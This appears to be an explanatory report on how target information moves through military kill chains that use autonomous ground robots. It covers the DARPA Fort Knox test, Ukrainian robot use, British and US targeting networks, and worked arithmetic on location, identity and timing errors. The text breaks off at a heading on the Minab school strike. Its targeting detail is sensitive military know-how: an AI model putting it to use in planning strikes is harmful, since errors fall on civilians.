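# Managing Information and Software in a Military Kill Chain with Autonomous Ground Systems

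## What is a kill chain, and what do ground robots do in it?

A kill chain is the series of steps by which a military force finds a target, strikes it and checks the result. The term applies both to an artillery battery firing at a position that a scout has radioed in and to a network of drones and computers. Armies have recently begun using ground robots, also called uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), to look for targets and report them, and some UGVs carry weapons. Each step depends on information from the step before, and software now produces, carries and displays much of that information. A wrong position or a faulty update near the start can lead to a strike on the wrong place.

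US forces divide the chain into six steps, mainly for targets that turn up during an operation:

- **Find:** a person or a sensor detects something that might be a target.
- **Fix:** people or software work out what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to act on.
- **Track:** the system keeps that position current. The product, also called a track, is a running estimate of where one detected object is and how it is moving.
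- **Target:** a commander or operator decides whether to attack, and with which effector. An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a gun, a missile, a jammer or a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has something to dive into).
- **Engage:** the effector acts.
- **Assess:** someone checks what the attack did and whether it needs repeating.

The British Army, which is building a targeting network called ASGARD, uses three stages: sense, decide and effect. Sense covers find, fix and track, while decide corresponds to target and effect to engage. Assessment has no stage of its own, since checking the result means sensing again. The three-stage version is easier to remember, but it blurs the difference between noticing an object and knowing exactly where it is, and many errors can occur between those two steps.

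Ground robots can serve at nearly every step of a kill chain. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Ground Vehicles* (2023), from the Pentagon research service DSIAC, lists their roles as scanning for threats, identifying them, relaying images of targets, and informing the decision to engage.

### Driving is one thing, choosing targets another

The word "autonomous" is ambiguous for a UGV because software may do one of its jobs and not the others. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a radio link or cable while watching its camera feed. With automated driving, a person sets a destination or route and software steers. With autonomous target selection, software chooses the object to attack without a person deciding. Many arrangements fall between automated driving and autonomous target selection, with software marking possible targets on a screen and a person picking among them.

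The Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, falls in that middle ground. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* reports that an operator drives it from a tablet, while AI trained on combat footage recognizes and tracks targets. One detection mode flags any movement in view, and another detects enemy soldiers at more than 2,000 feet. The robot's target recognition is quite advanced, but it has no reported ability to drive itself. Many supply robots can drive themselves but lack advanced target recognition.

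Press accounts often don't distinguish between these functions. In August 2026, during a US Army exercise called Project Sandhills at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, drones attacked a driverless mine-clearing truck. The truck destroyed them with an "automated turret", according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). Another Military Times article on the project, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), describes a counter-drone turret with a "human-authorized effector". If this was the same turret, both descriptions can be right, because it could aim automatically and still need a person's permission to fire.

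Two common terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the software cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the software can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

### The Fort Knox test

On 15 October 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran four UGVs through a nearly complete kill chain at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reported that US European Command had requested the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy forces. A week later the US Army published its own account, which OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* summarises in detail.

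The exercise opened with a simulated tip from satellite imagery. An operator assigned the mission, and the vehicles then drove themselves. To set a route, the operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles read the terrain with their own sensors. One vehicle went ahead while the other three stayed back. Halfway up a hill, its software detected a possible target, and it stopped until it received orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards (275 metres) away. The last vehicle then came forward to assess the result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

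| US step | British stage | Event at Fort Knox | Machine or person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sense | A tip arrives, the lead robot searches the area and detects a possible target | A person assigned the search; the machine drove and detected |
| Fix | Sense | The system places the target about 300 yards away | Probably the machine; the published accounts give no method |
| Track | Sense | Software follows the detected object | Machine |
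| Target | Decide | The operator reviews an image of the detection and approves the attack | Person |
| Engage | Effect | A simulated rocket hits the target | Simulated weapon, after a person's approval |
| Assess | Sense again | The last robot moves up over the ridge to observe | The machine moved; who judged the damage is unclear |

The middle of the table is the best documented part. Jason Gregory, DARPA's technical adviser on the project, told the Army that movement, detection and tracking were all autonomous, but that the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". A human was therefore in the loop, at least for the attack. According to OKDiario, the operator judged each detection from a cropped image. In effect, the robot made a target nomination, which is a proposal that someone consider an object for attack, and the operator decided whether to approve it.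 If the detector missed an object, the operator would have received no image of it.

The reports are vaguer about the ends of the chain. Neither Tom's Hardware nor OKDiario identifies what launched the simulated rocket, or explains how the system measured the target's position and how far off that measurement might have been. Three of the four vehicles carried drones that could have flown closer for a better view, or attacked, but no one has reported that the rocket strike depended on them. Only Tom's Hardware describes the last robot's move as an assessment.

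The test was also a demonstration in front of about two dozen military and government visitors. OKDiario points out that the Army released no figures on hits, misses or response times. The test therefore provides decent evidence that the steps can be joined together, but almost none about how often the combined system gets the answer right. DARPA planned another test for December, this time with soldiers giving their opinions.

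The driving software has a longer public history than the target detection software. It comes from a DARPA programme called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which began in 2021. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the product as a "stack" of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that any ground vehicle with suitable sensors can run, without GPS or a mapped route. In November 2025 soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, suggested that robots could take over from human scouts who now go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. This work is about getting a sensor to the right place. Recognising a target from there is a separate problem, and a vehicle's driving performance is no evidence that it can do so reliably.

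### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ground robots have had their largest combat trial in Ukraine. An early landmark was a December 2024 assault near the village of Lyptsi, in Kharkiv region. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who writes on military adaptation, recounts in an October 2026 essay that Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions there with dozens of UGVs and first-person-view drones (small aircraft that a pilot flies through a video feed). The ground vehicles carried out surveillance, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Ryan does not count the attack as fully autonomous because the vehicles still needed human operators.

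Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The defence ministry's statement, quoted in Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026), calls these logistics and evacuation missions, so the figures do not count strikes. The robots take ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back. The ministry tied the record to ePoints, a scheme in which units earn points for robot missions and exchange them for more equipment. The scheme gives units a reason to report every mission as well as to use robots, so some of the growth may come from more complete reporting.

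Combat makes up the smaller share of ground robots' work, but their combat roles vary. According to Ryan, UGVs scouted, jammed, guarded flanks, laid and cleared mines, fired grenade launchers and detonated against Russian positions during Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian offensive around Lyman that became public in September 2026. Ukrainian units also used heavy bomber drones to carry UGVs to the flanks and rear of Russian positions.

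Robots on their own have a mixed record. In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* treated the capture as a milestone but argued that ground robots would matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. In early November, Russian sources reported an assault near Lyman by 28 armed UGVs, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others carrying explosives to detonate on arrival, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. No soldiers went with them, and Russian drones won the encounter, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). Axe thought the defeat would not matter much, given how many robots Ukraine is building, and he may be right. But a robot maker interviewed by the journalist David Kirichenko said combat UGVs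 are scarce because the doctrine for using them in large numbers is still unfinished.

Russia also uses ground robots at scale, although the figures are inconsistent. Ukraine claimed more than 4,000 hits on Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, while its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts may use different definitions, since a hit need not destroy anything. Because they disagree, neither is a safe measure of what the strikes achieved.

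Most Ukrainian ground robot missions are probably still driven remotely. The ministry's mission count does not separate remote from automated driving, but self-driving missions were still being reported as world firsts in November 2026. That month, soldiers of a National Guard drone regiment announced that a robot had driven itself nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission, along a route they had scanned with a laser beforehand to build a 3D model. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* presented this as a world first. Days later the manufacturer Tencore claimed its own world first, for a 17-hour run. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) notes that the company had earlier called its first combat mission, in the summer, only "maybe" the world's first.

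Whoever was first, if a self-driven mission was still worth announcing as a first at the end of 2026, such missions can have been only a small fraction of October's 31,398, and a person was steering on nearly all the others. Short stretches of automated driving may be more common than that, since nobody issues press releases about them.

Ukraine ordered 25,000 UGVs in the first half of 2026, and its forces have about 550 models from 270 domestic manufacturers, according to BGR. A Ukrainian officer complained that the parts, motors and power connectors all differ. The software is unlikely to be more uniform, and an army with 550 models will struggle to track which software versions each one runs.

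### Western armies are still mostly testing

The US Army has fewer robots in the field than Ukraine but more elaborate plans for them. Croxton (2026) observed in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American UGVs are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys. According to Military Times, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026, whose priorities include autonomous reconnaissance, target acquisition and fires, with fielding by fiscal 2028. The Army has also picked four companies to build robots that breach minefields, and plans to assess them in early 2027.

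Armed robots already appear in training. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *Vehicle recovery mission* shows a Hunter Wolf UGV of the 101st Airborne Division on watch at a Louisiana exercise in April 2026, armed with a .50-calibre machine gun that a soldier operates remotely.

There is little evidence on how soldiers cope with mixed teams of crewed and robotic vehicles. In one Army Research Laboratory study, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation running a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a set of launched drones against a human-controlled enemy. Their reported workload stayed stable as missions grew more complex. That is encouraging for the formation tested, but as Military Times cautioned, it does not show a real brigade manoeuvring autonomously. Soldiers in a simulation also don't face field conditions such as mud.

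### Why land is harder than air

Terrain is a large part of what makes driving harder to automate than flying. An aircraft at a few hundred feet has little to hit, but a ground vehicle has to assess every metre in front of it. In an experiment at Fort Irwin, California, RACER vehicles made more than 55 driverless runs and reached about 25 miles per hour (DARPA, 2023). Yet they covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of only 10 miles per hour. Rocks, bushes, ditches and trees slowed them, and any of these could disable a vehicle that handled it badly. The software has improved since then, but terrain still causes problems. At Army trials of supply robots in Hawaii in November 2026, evaluators saw machines that lacked mobility or carried their weight too high to stay stable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. One official said that a robot that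 struggles in jungle might still do well in Europe.

Software has the same trouble with unfamiliar ground. Young told DARPA that retraining a driving model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. This is very useful for a unit that has just arrived in an area, but it also means that a vehicle's software can change overnight and somebody has to check the new version.

Concealment is another problem for ground robots. A camera a metre or two above the ground cannot see over a crest or through a hedge, and people who expect an attack deliberately hide behind both. For driving, RACER's software predicts what probably lies beyond the visible ground and slows the vehicle when the evidence is poor. Such a guess is good enough for choosing a speed but a much worse basis for deciding what is behind a wall, and a track can go stale as soon as its object moves out of sight. One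 reason to put drones on ground robots, as at Fort Knox, is to get the camera higher.

Hills, buildings and vegetation also block radio signals that would easily reach an aircraft, and jamming disrupts them further. A remotely driven robot needs a steady video link, so a weak link is a strong reason to automate the driving. Armies therefore want autonomy most in rough, cluttered terrain, where it is also hardest to provide. The Ukrainian soldiers behind the 20-kilometre run said one reason for using autonomy was that the robot could keep working when communications or Starlink, the satellite internet service, had problems, UA.News reported.

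Finally, ground robots operate where people live. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* that the robots that haul ammunition and evacuate wounded soldiers in Ukraine now also bring civilians out of contested ground. Those civilians are walking, hiding and waiting for help in the same places where armed robots search for soldiers, so a detection mode that flags any movement will flag them too.

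## How does target information travel from a robot's sensor to a weapon?

A detection goes through about ten steps between a robot's camera and a weapon, and most of what the camera recorded is lost along the way. The weapon's operators receive a short message with a position, a label and perhaps a picture. How well anyone can judge that message depends on which information the earlier steps kept.

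The fullest public description of the whole path is in *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025), a paper by the German robot maker ARX Robotics. The paper, which is in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the German army needs ground robots. It describes a British exercise in Kenya in October and November 2025, in which ARX's tracked robot, the Gereon, spotted vehicles and Helsing's HX-2 loitering munitions attacked them. ARX has a commercial interest in this account, but *UGVs put to the test*, an article in the British Army's magazine Soldier, confirms the outline. It describes a Gereon locating an armoured vehicle and sending the data to battlegroup headquarters so that a loitering munition can hit it.

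ARX did not describe the messages themselves. SAPIENT, a British government specification for how sensors report what they detect, is a good guide to what such messages can contain. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) describes the specification field by field. ARX names other interfaces for the Gereon, so the messages the robot sent in Kenya may have differed from SAPIENT's.

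### From camera frame to track

People make the first selection of target information when they decide where the robot's camera will point, because nothing outside its view enters the chain. In Kenya, they stationed the Gereon beyond their own front line, up to 12 kilometres from its operator, where it stayed ready for more than 48 hours to watch the route they expected the enemy to take. Each **sensor frame** adds a picture, a time and a viewing direction.

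**Classification** comes next, and on the Gereon it is automatic. Typically, software marks a region of the frame, attaches a label such as "vehicle" and scores how well the region fits the label. It then ignores the rest of the picture and any object that scores below a threshold. SAPIENT lets a sensor send several possible classes with a probability for each, which preserves some of the uncertainty that is lost when a system sends only the top label.

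A weapon needs a **position estimate** for the target as well as a label. A single camera image gives a direction but no distance, so software has to combine the robot's own position and heading with a range from a source such as a laser or a terrain map. Each input adds some error to the resulting coordinates. If the robot's heading is off by one degree, the calculated position of a target two kilometres away will be off by about 35 metres. The distance by which a reported position may be wrong is called the target location error. The Gereon used a laser designator and advanced optics, and ARX calls the resulting positions precise but gives no error figure.

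Software then joins detections from successive frames into a **track**, adding an identity number, a speed, a direction and often a prediction of where the object will be next. The individual detections are usually no longer visible after this step, including any that fitted the track badly. In SAPIENT, a track is a series of reports with the same object number, so it is accurate only if the software matched the right detections.

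### From message to merged picture

The robot has to send a message, usually over a weak or crowded radio link. SAPIENT sensors normally keep the raw data and send only the results of their processing, with a web link to any image an operator might need. The 2023 version also replaced a readable text format with a binary one, which cut message size by about 60%. The Gereon also sent live video, which helps the people at headquarters but takes far more capacity than a position and a label.

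When a link fails, the message has to wait. In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a list of problems for industry to solve, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for systems that store reports during an outage and forward the most urgent first when the connection returns. Reports can therefore arrive late and out of order. The arrival time may be misleading, so the receiver needs to know when the sensor saw the object.

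Software at headquarters or on a nearby computer **merges** the robot's report with others, perhaps from a drone and a radar. It matches reports of the same object and combines them into one position and identity. This tends to erase disagreements between the sources. SAPIENT has fields that link merged and original detections in both directions, so that someone can look up what went into a merged detection. Without those links, two reports from the same camera can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

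### From nomination to assessment

A person or a program then makes a **target nomination**, usually with a priority and a suggested weapon. Objects that rank low may never reach a commander's screen. In Kenya, the commander saw the Gereon's images and data and a recommendation from a decision-support system.

**Approval** comes from a named commander or operator with engagement authority, the right to order an attack. It turns a proposal into an order and may add limits on time, place or weapon. In ARX's account, this is the only step between detection and the damage check where a person clearly acts.

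**Tasking** sends the order to an effector. The crew or munition needs only the target's position and some means of recognising it, so most of the record is not sent, including any doubts about identity. SAPIENT is designed so that software generates most sensor tasks automatically, but an operator can override it where an effector needs a person in the loop. The HX-2s in Kenya kept receiving the target's current position and new images from the Gereon after the commander's decision. Such updates improve the odds of hitting a moving vehicle, but they also meant that the munitions acted on a later version of the record than the one the commander approved.

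Finally, the Gereon completed the **assessment** by observing the target again and confirming the hit. Using the same robot to find the target and assess the strike saves time, but it is a weak check on the target's identity. If the robot had mistaken a farm truck for a military one, it would still have confirmed a successful hit.

ARX reports that the combined system succeeded in all 15 missions, each within a few minutes, in difficult weather and varied light. ARX does not define success. Even if all 15 missions did succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

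### What a target record needs

Everyone after the robot in the kill chain works from the target record, the data held on one possible target. The table lists the information they need to judge the target and how fully SAPIENT's detection report provides it.

| Field | What a later stage learns from it | SAPIENT detection report |
|---|---|---|
| Position with error | Where the object is, and how far off that may be | Position required, error optional |
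| Time of observation | How old the information is | Time of sending required; no separate observation time |
| Source | Which sensor reported it, and which earlier reports it draws on | Sender required, links to earlier reports optional |
| Identity and confidence | What the object probably is, and how probable that is | Optional |
| Track | Whether it is the same object as before, and where it is heading | Object number required, velocity optional |
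| Model version | Which software produced the label | No dedicated field |
| Restrictions | Who may see the record, and what they may use it for | No dedicated field |

A valid SAPIENT detection report can therefore indicate only that something is at a given location. That is reasonable for a format that has to serve everything from a simple tripwire to a radar, and Marshall and colleagues do not expect any one sensor to fill every field. But the receiving software must treat a blank error field as "unknown", because treating it as zero would make the crudest sensor on the network look like the most accurate.

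Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. A SAPIENT sensor reports its typical errors when it first connects, although these may be a poor guide to the error in a single detection made through rain at dusk. A developer could also put a model version in the detection report's free-form metadata, but this works only if the receiving software is written to read it.

Recording the model version with every nomination lets staff find the suspect ones in minutes if, for example, a unit discovers that last week's update makes the detector confuse tractors with armoured vehicles. Without the version, staff would have to distrust either all the nominations or none of them.

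Restrictions are the hardest field to preserve. A robot's own report may be open to every soldier in a brigade, but once software merges it with a secret intelligence source, the gun crew may not be cleared to see the result. Restrictions can also limit how data are used. For example, a position may be accurate enough to send a drone for a closer look but too rough to fire at. The ministry's Challenge Book asks industry how to keep such handling rules attached when data are combined, and how to preserve provenance, the verifiable history of where the data came from. The ministry evidently does not think it has solved these problems.

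### Fixed chains and webs

In a fixed chain, a particular sensor feeds a particular weapon through a purpose-built link. The arrangement is easy to test, and the gun crew learns how the sensor tends to behave. But if the sensor breaks or the gun is out of range, another working sensor or gun nearby may be no help.

In a kill web, any sensor can in principle send target information to any weapon. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gave a hypothetical example in a May 2026 briefing. A ground radar detects what may be a tank, and the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the position, and the system matches the target with the best weapon nearby, which could be a tank, an armed drone or artillery.

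Linking each type of sensor directly to each type of weapon quickly becomes impractical. Twenty types of sensor and ten types of weapon would need 200 links. Only 30 are needed if each type connects once to a common data layer, a set of shared services through which sensors, applications and weapons exchange data. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, has built shared software called the Single Information Environment on this principle. One of its managers said that a single interface per system could cut integration time to hours or days.

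Although the saving applies to building connections, all 200 combinations of sensor and weapon still need testing, because a position accurate enough for one weapon may be too rough for another. The people operating the weapon may also never have worked with the sensor, so the record has to include what a crew familiar with it would already know.

Connected systems also need to interpret data the same way. A detection scored 0.8 may be right 80% of the time from one detector and only half the time from another, though both scores fit the same field. The Challenge Book calls for a master catalogue of entities and a shared vocabulary. For metadata (data that describe other data), it asks for translation between schemes rather than a single scheme, since old equipment and allies' equipment will never all match. However, an error estimate is lost in translation if the receiving format has no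 place for it.

Shared formats change too. SAPIENT's 2023 version moved to binary, renamed fields and changed data types. Each set of message definitions includes a version label, but only for information, and the specification has no formal procedure for settling which version two systems will use. The British Standards Institution has since issued SAPIENT as a "Flex", a type of document that, according to Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files*, will probably change from time to time. An army that adopts SAPIENT will have to keep many manufacturers on the same version.

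### Britain's Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD

Britain plans to build a web of this kind across all its armed forces, called the Digital Targeting Web. POST describes it as a series of connected systems that link sensors, "deciders" and effectors, with people making the decisions. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025 and promised a first usable version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The army's contributing project is ASGARD, and the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force have their own.

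The British Army says ASGARD includes a data system for soldiers on foot, a long-range attack drone called DART 250 and a mission support network that speeds up the kill chain. Troops took a prototype to Estonia for a NATO exercise in May 2025. In *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, Rozouvan gives ASGARD's sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. The software identifies and prioritises targets and suggests a weapon before a person decides.

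A senior officer told reporters at ASGARD's unveiling that the digital targeting chain used to take hours or even days and now takes seconds or minutes. These ranges are so broad that the speedup could be anything from a few times to many thousands of times.

In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to help supply the software between sensor and weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Their four-year framework concentrates on the "decide" stage and includes data integration, applications, and storage and computing near the front. With that many suppliers, ASGARD will depend heavily on shared formats. The campaign group Drone Wars UK opposes the aim of faster targeting because it expects this to weaken human oversight and kill more civilians.

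### The tenfold claim from Kenya

On 24 November 2026, ARX announced that it had become the first company to connect a ground robot to ASGARD. Two Gereon robots took part in that year's Haraka Storm exercise in Kenya with the British Army's 4 Brigade. According to the company, as reported in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026), the system identified targets and sent the information into ASGARD, which made the sense-decide-effect process ten times faster. Soldiers also used a Gereon as a remote sentry over a supply route.

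The tenfold figure comes only from ARX, which published no baseline or method for it. Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) pointed out that the company gave no times from before or after the integration and did not explain which tasks the AI had performed. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* later repeated the figure as fact, with ARX as its only source.

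ARX's claim of a tenfold improvement is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 exercise. If detection to strike already took only a few minutes, a tenfold improvement would leave well under a minute for the commander to decide and the munition to fly. ARX was therefore probably comparing the robots with a slower method, such as soldiers reporting by voice radio, or timing only part of the process. If the comparison was with a slower method, much of the gain would come from ASGARD, and a soldier with a tablet might achieve something similar.

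A large speed-up is believable, because with a digital message nobody has to read coordinates over the radio or type them in. But none of these three articles mentions a strike on a target that the robots found in 2026, or how many of the robots' reports were wrong. The exercise supports the narrower claim that a ground robot can put target data directly into ASGARD. Soldiers may soon have to rely on that connection, because 4 Brigade is due to deploy to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027.

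### The US Army's NGC2

ARX also took eight Gereons to Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a multinational exercise in California, according to Defence Leaders' *ARX Robotics UGVs Prove Combat-Ready in Largest Project Convergence Exercise Yet*. The US Army used the exercise as the main trial of its own common data layer, part of its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system.

U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) lists four layers in NGC2: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. The transport layer is the radios and other links, the infrastructure layer is the computers, the data layer holds and shares information, and the applications are the programs soldiers use. A robot's target report would travel over the transport layer into the data layer, where an intelligence program and an artillery program could both read it.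 In older systems, each program tended to keep its own data, and staff had to move information between programs.

The Army began with two NGC2 prototypes. A team led by Anduril, an American defence technology company, equipped the 4th Infantry Division, while Lockheed Martin led the work for the 25th. Different data layers would have left the two divisions with the problem that NGC2 was meant to remove, so on 22 June 2026 the Army announced a common data layer baseline, a shared software foundation for both. It aims to sync the divisions by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*).

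U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) explains who supplies what. Anduril leads, and its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry together provide a "data mesh", which spreads data across computers from the front line to the cloud. A third company, Raft, supplies three kinds of tool:

- **Registries** list which data and services exist, so that a program can find them.
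- **Transformation tools** convert data from one format to another.
- **Federation** lets programs use data held in separate places without first gathering it all into one store.

The baseline makes it easier to move a target record between divisions, but each division has a lead company that adapts applications, algorithms and hardware to its commander's needs. Two divisions could therefore run different detection software and attach different meanings to the same confidence score.

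In trials in May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division ran more than 160 front-line computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electronic attack, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The same month, the 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, weapons and airspace management across Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States. After the July exercise in California, the Army declared the system ready to expand. The device counts show that the network can carry the load, but not how many target reports arrived late, incomplete or attached to the wrong object. The Army's announcement of the baseline doesn't give those figures either.

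Anduril's contract to continue the work, signed on 30 September, is worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years. Nine other companies will share $93.6 million to write applications on the same layer, as Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reported. A common layer is commercially appealing because a small company can write a useful program without building a network first. It also makes the Army dependent on whoever maintains the layer and lets an intruder reach a great deal from one place.

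The next user of NGC2 is I Corps, which commands soldiers across the Indo-Pacific. Its units can be thousands of miles apart and may lose contact for long periods. During that time, two headquarters could update the same track separately and end up with different versions. Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps* reports that Anduril expects to cover the corps by the end of 2027. There is no fixed plan for the divisions after that. The commander responsible for fielding NGC2 said the pace depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

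### What still blocks integration

*The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, finds that the British project has strong foundations and has made real technical progress. Britain has further to go, however, and most of the obstacles Sylvia identifies are organisational.

The most basic remaining step is for the ministry to publish its reference architecture and standards, the common plan for how the parts fit together. Individual pieces such as SAPIENT are public, but a robot maker also needs to know which pieces the web will use, in which versions, and what a complete target record must contain. Until then, each company has to ask someone. Sylvia recommends more consistent contact between the ministry, industry and users, with less reliance on informal relationships, which probably favours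 companies that already know the right people.

Sylvia also calls for more authority and resources for the web's leaders, more people with digital skills, and clearer signals about funding and demand. Companies are unlikely to invest in connecting their products to a web that may not have a budget. POST adds that the Digital Backbone, the ministry's programme for the underlying networks and cloud services, is behind schedule, and that older, separate systems may be hard to connect.

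Another recommendation is to test integration at realistic scale, across land, sea and air, and to measure results on the battlefield as well as the flow of data. The test in Kenya, which used two robots with one brigade, was a start towards that. The US Army has tested at far greater scale, partly because it chose a group of companies and built on their products. Britain is relying more on common standards that many suppliers can meet. This should leave it less dependent on one supplier, but industry will help write those standards, and RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* warned in 2025 that vendors could skew them in their favour.

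It will be difficult to tell whether Britain has met its 2027 deadline. The same commentary noted that the web has no defined end state, which lets it keep improving but makes progress hard to judge. The ministry could connect a few systems and say it has built a web. A better measure would be the number of sensor and weapon pairs that can exchange a target record without losing its error estimate, source or restrictions.

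## How does target information become wrong or out of date?

Target information can fail in four main ways: the position is wrong, the identity is wrong, the data are out of date, or somebody noticed a problem but the warning never reached the person making the decision. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how large errors of position, identity and age can become. Missed warnings are harder to quantify, but the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a well-reported example.

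### Wrong place

Suppose a UGV detects an object 2,000 metres away while its heading is off by half a degree. It will report a position about 17 metres to one side of the object (2,000 × tan 0.5°). The UGV's estimate of its own position will be slightly off too. If that error is typically 5 metres and is independent of the heading error, the target location error is about 18 metres (√(17.5² + 5²)). This is less than the sum of the two errors, 22 metres, because independent errors partly cancel out on average.

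Most of this error comes from the heading. Halving the heading error would cut the total to about 10 metres, while knowing the robot's own position perfectly would only cut it to 17.

Eighteen metres is a typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, about a third of reports will be off to the side by more than that, and one in 20 by more than 36 metres. An error figure in a target record is therefore ambiguous unless the record also gives the share of reports that fall within it.

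Errors in distance can be much larger. A robot without a laser rangefinder may have to estimate distance by calculating where its line of sight meets the ground. From a camera 1.5 metres up on flat ground, the line to an object 2,000 metres away slopes down by about 0.04 degrees. An error of 0.01 degrees in that slope would change the calculated distance to roughly 1,600 or 2,600 metres. From a drone 100 metres up, the same error would change it by only about 7 metres.

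Repeated reports don't always help. If jamming shifts a robot's estimate of its own position by 300 metres, all its reports will shift by the same amount and still agree with each other.

How much 18 metres matters depends on the weapon. A loitering munition with a camera can look for the target when it arrives, but a coordinate-guided missile will hit whatever is at those coordinates, which in a town could be a neighbouring house.

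### Wrong identity

When targets are rare, most of a classifier's alerts can be wrong even if its error rates are low. For example, a classifier might detect 95% of real targets and wrongly flag 1% of other objects, in an area where one object in 1,000 is a target. Out of 100,000 objects, it would flag 95 of the 100 targets and 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, would be right.

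The result depends heavily on how common targets are. The table uses the same classifier and 100,000 objects throughout.

| Objects that are targets | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

A manufacturer that tests a detector on a range where one object in ten is a target could truthfully report that 91% of its alerts are right, but soldiers who use it near a town full of cars and tractors would find most alerts wrong.

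Requiring a higher score before the software flags an object would reduce false alerts, but the software would miss more real targets, especially hidden ones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article puts the accuracy of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, at roughly 60%, though that figure is probably a few years old. A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show what share of alerts are correct, because it combines missed targets with false alarms.

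### Data that have aged

An object moving at 5 metres per second, about the speed of a cyclist, may be up to 200 metres from its reported position when the report is 40 seconds old. It could be anywhere in a circle of about 12.5 hectares. After only four seconds, the distance it has moved can exceed the 18-metre location error.

Software can reduce the problem by predicting where the object is now from the track's speed and direction. This works well for a truck on a long straight road. But if the truck stopped just after the robot saw it, the prediction would be 200 metres wrong.

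A report can easily be delayed by 40 seconds while it waits for a radio link, goes through merging software and sits on a screen until someone reads it. The receiver may not be able to detect the full delay. A SAPIENT report is timestamped when it is sent, so one that spent 30 seconds inside the robot will look new.

The parts of a target record go out of date at different rates. A vehicle's recorded position can become useless within seconds, even though the vehicle's identity hasn't changed. A building's position stays correct for as long as the building stands, but its use can change completely.

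### The Minab school strike

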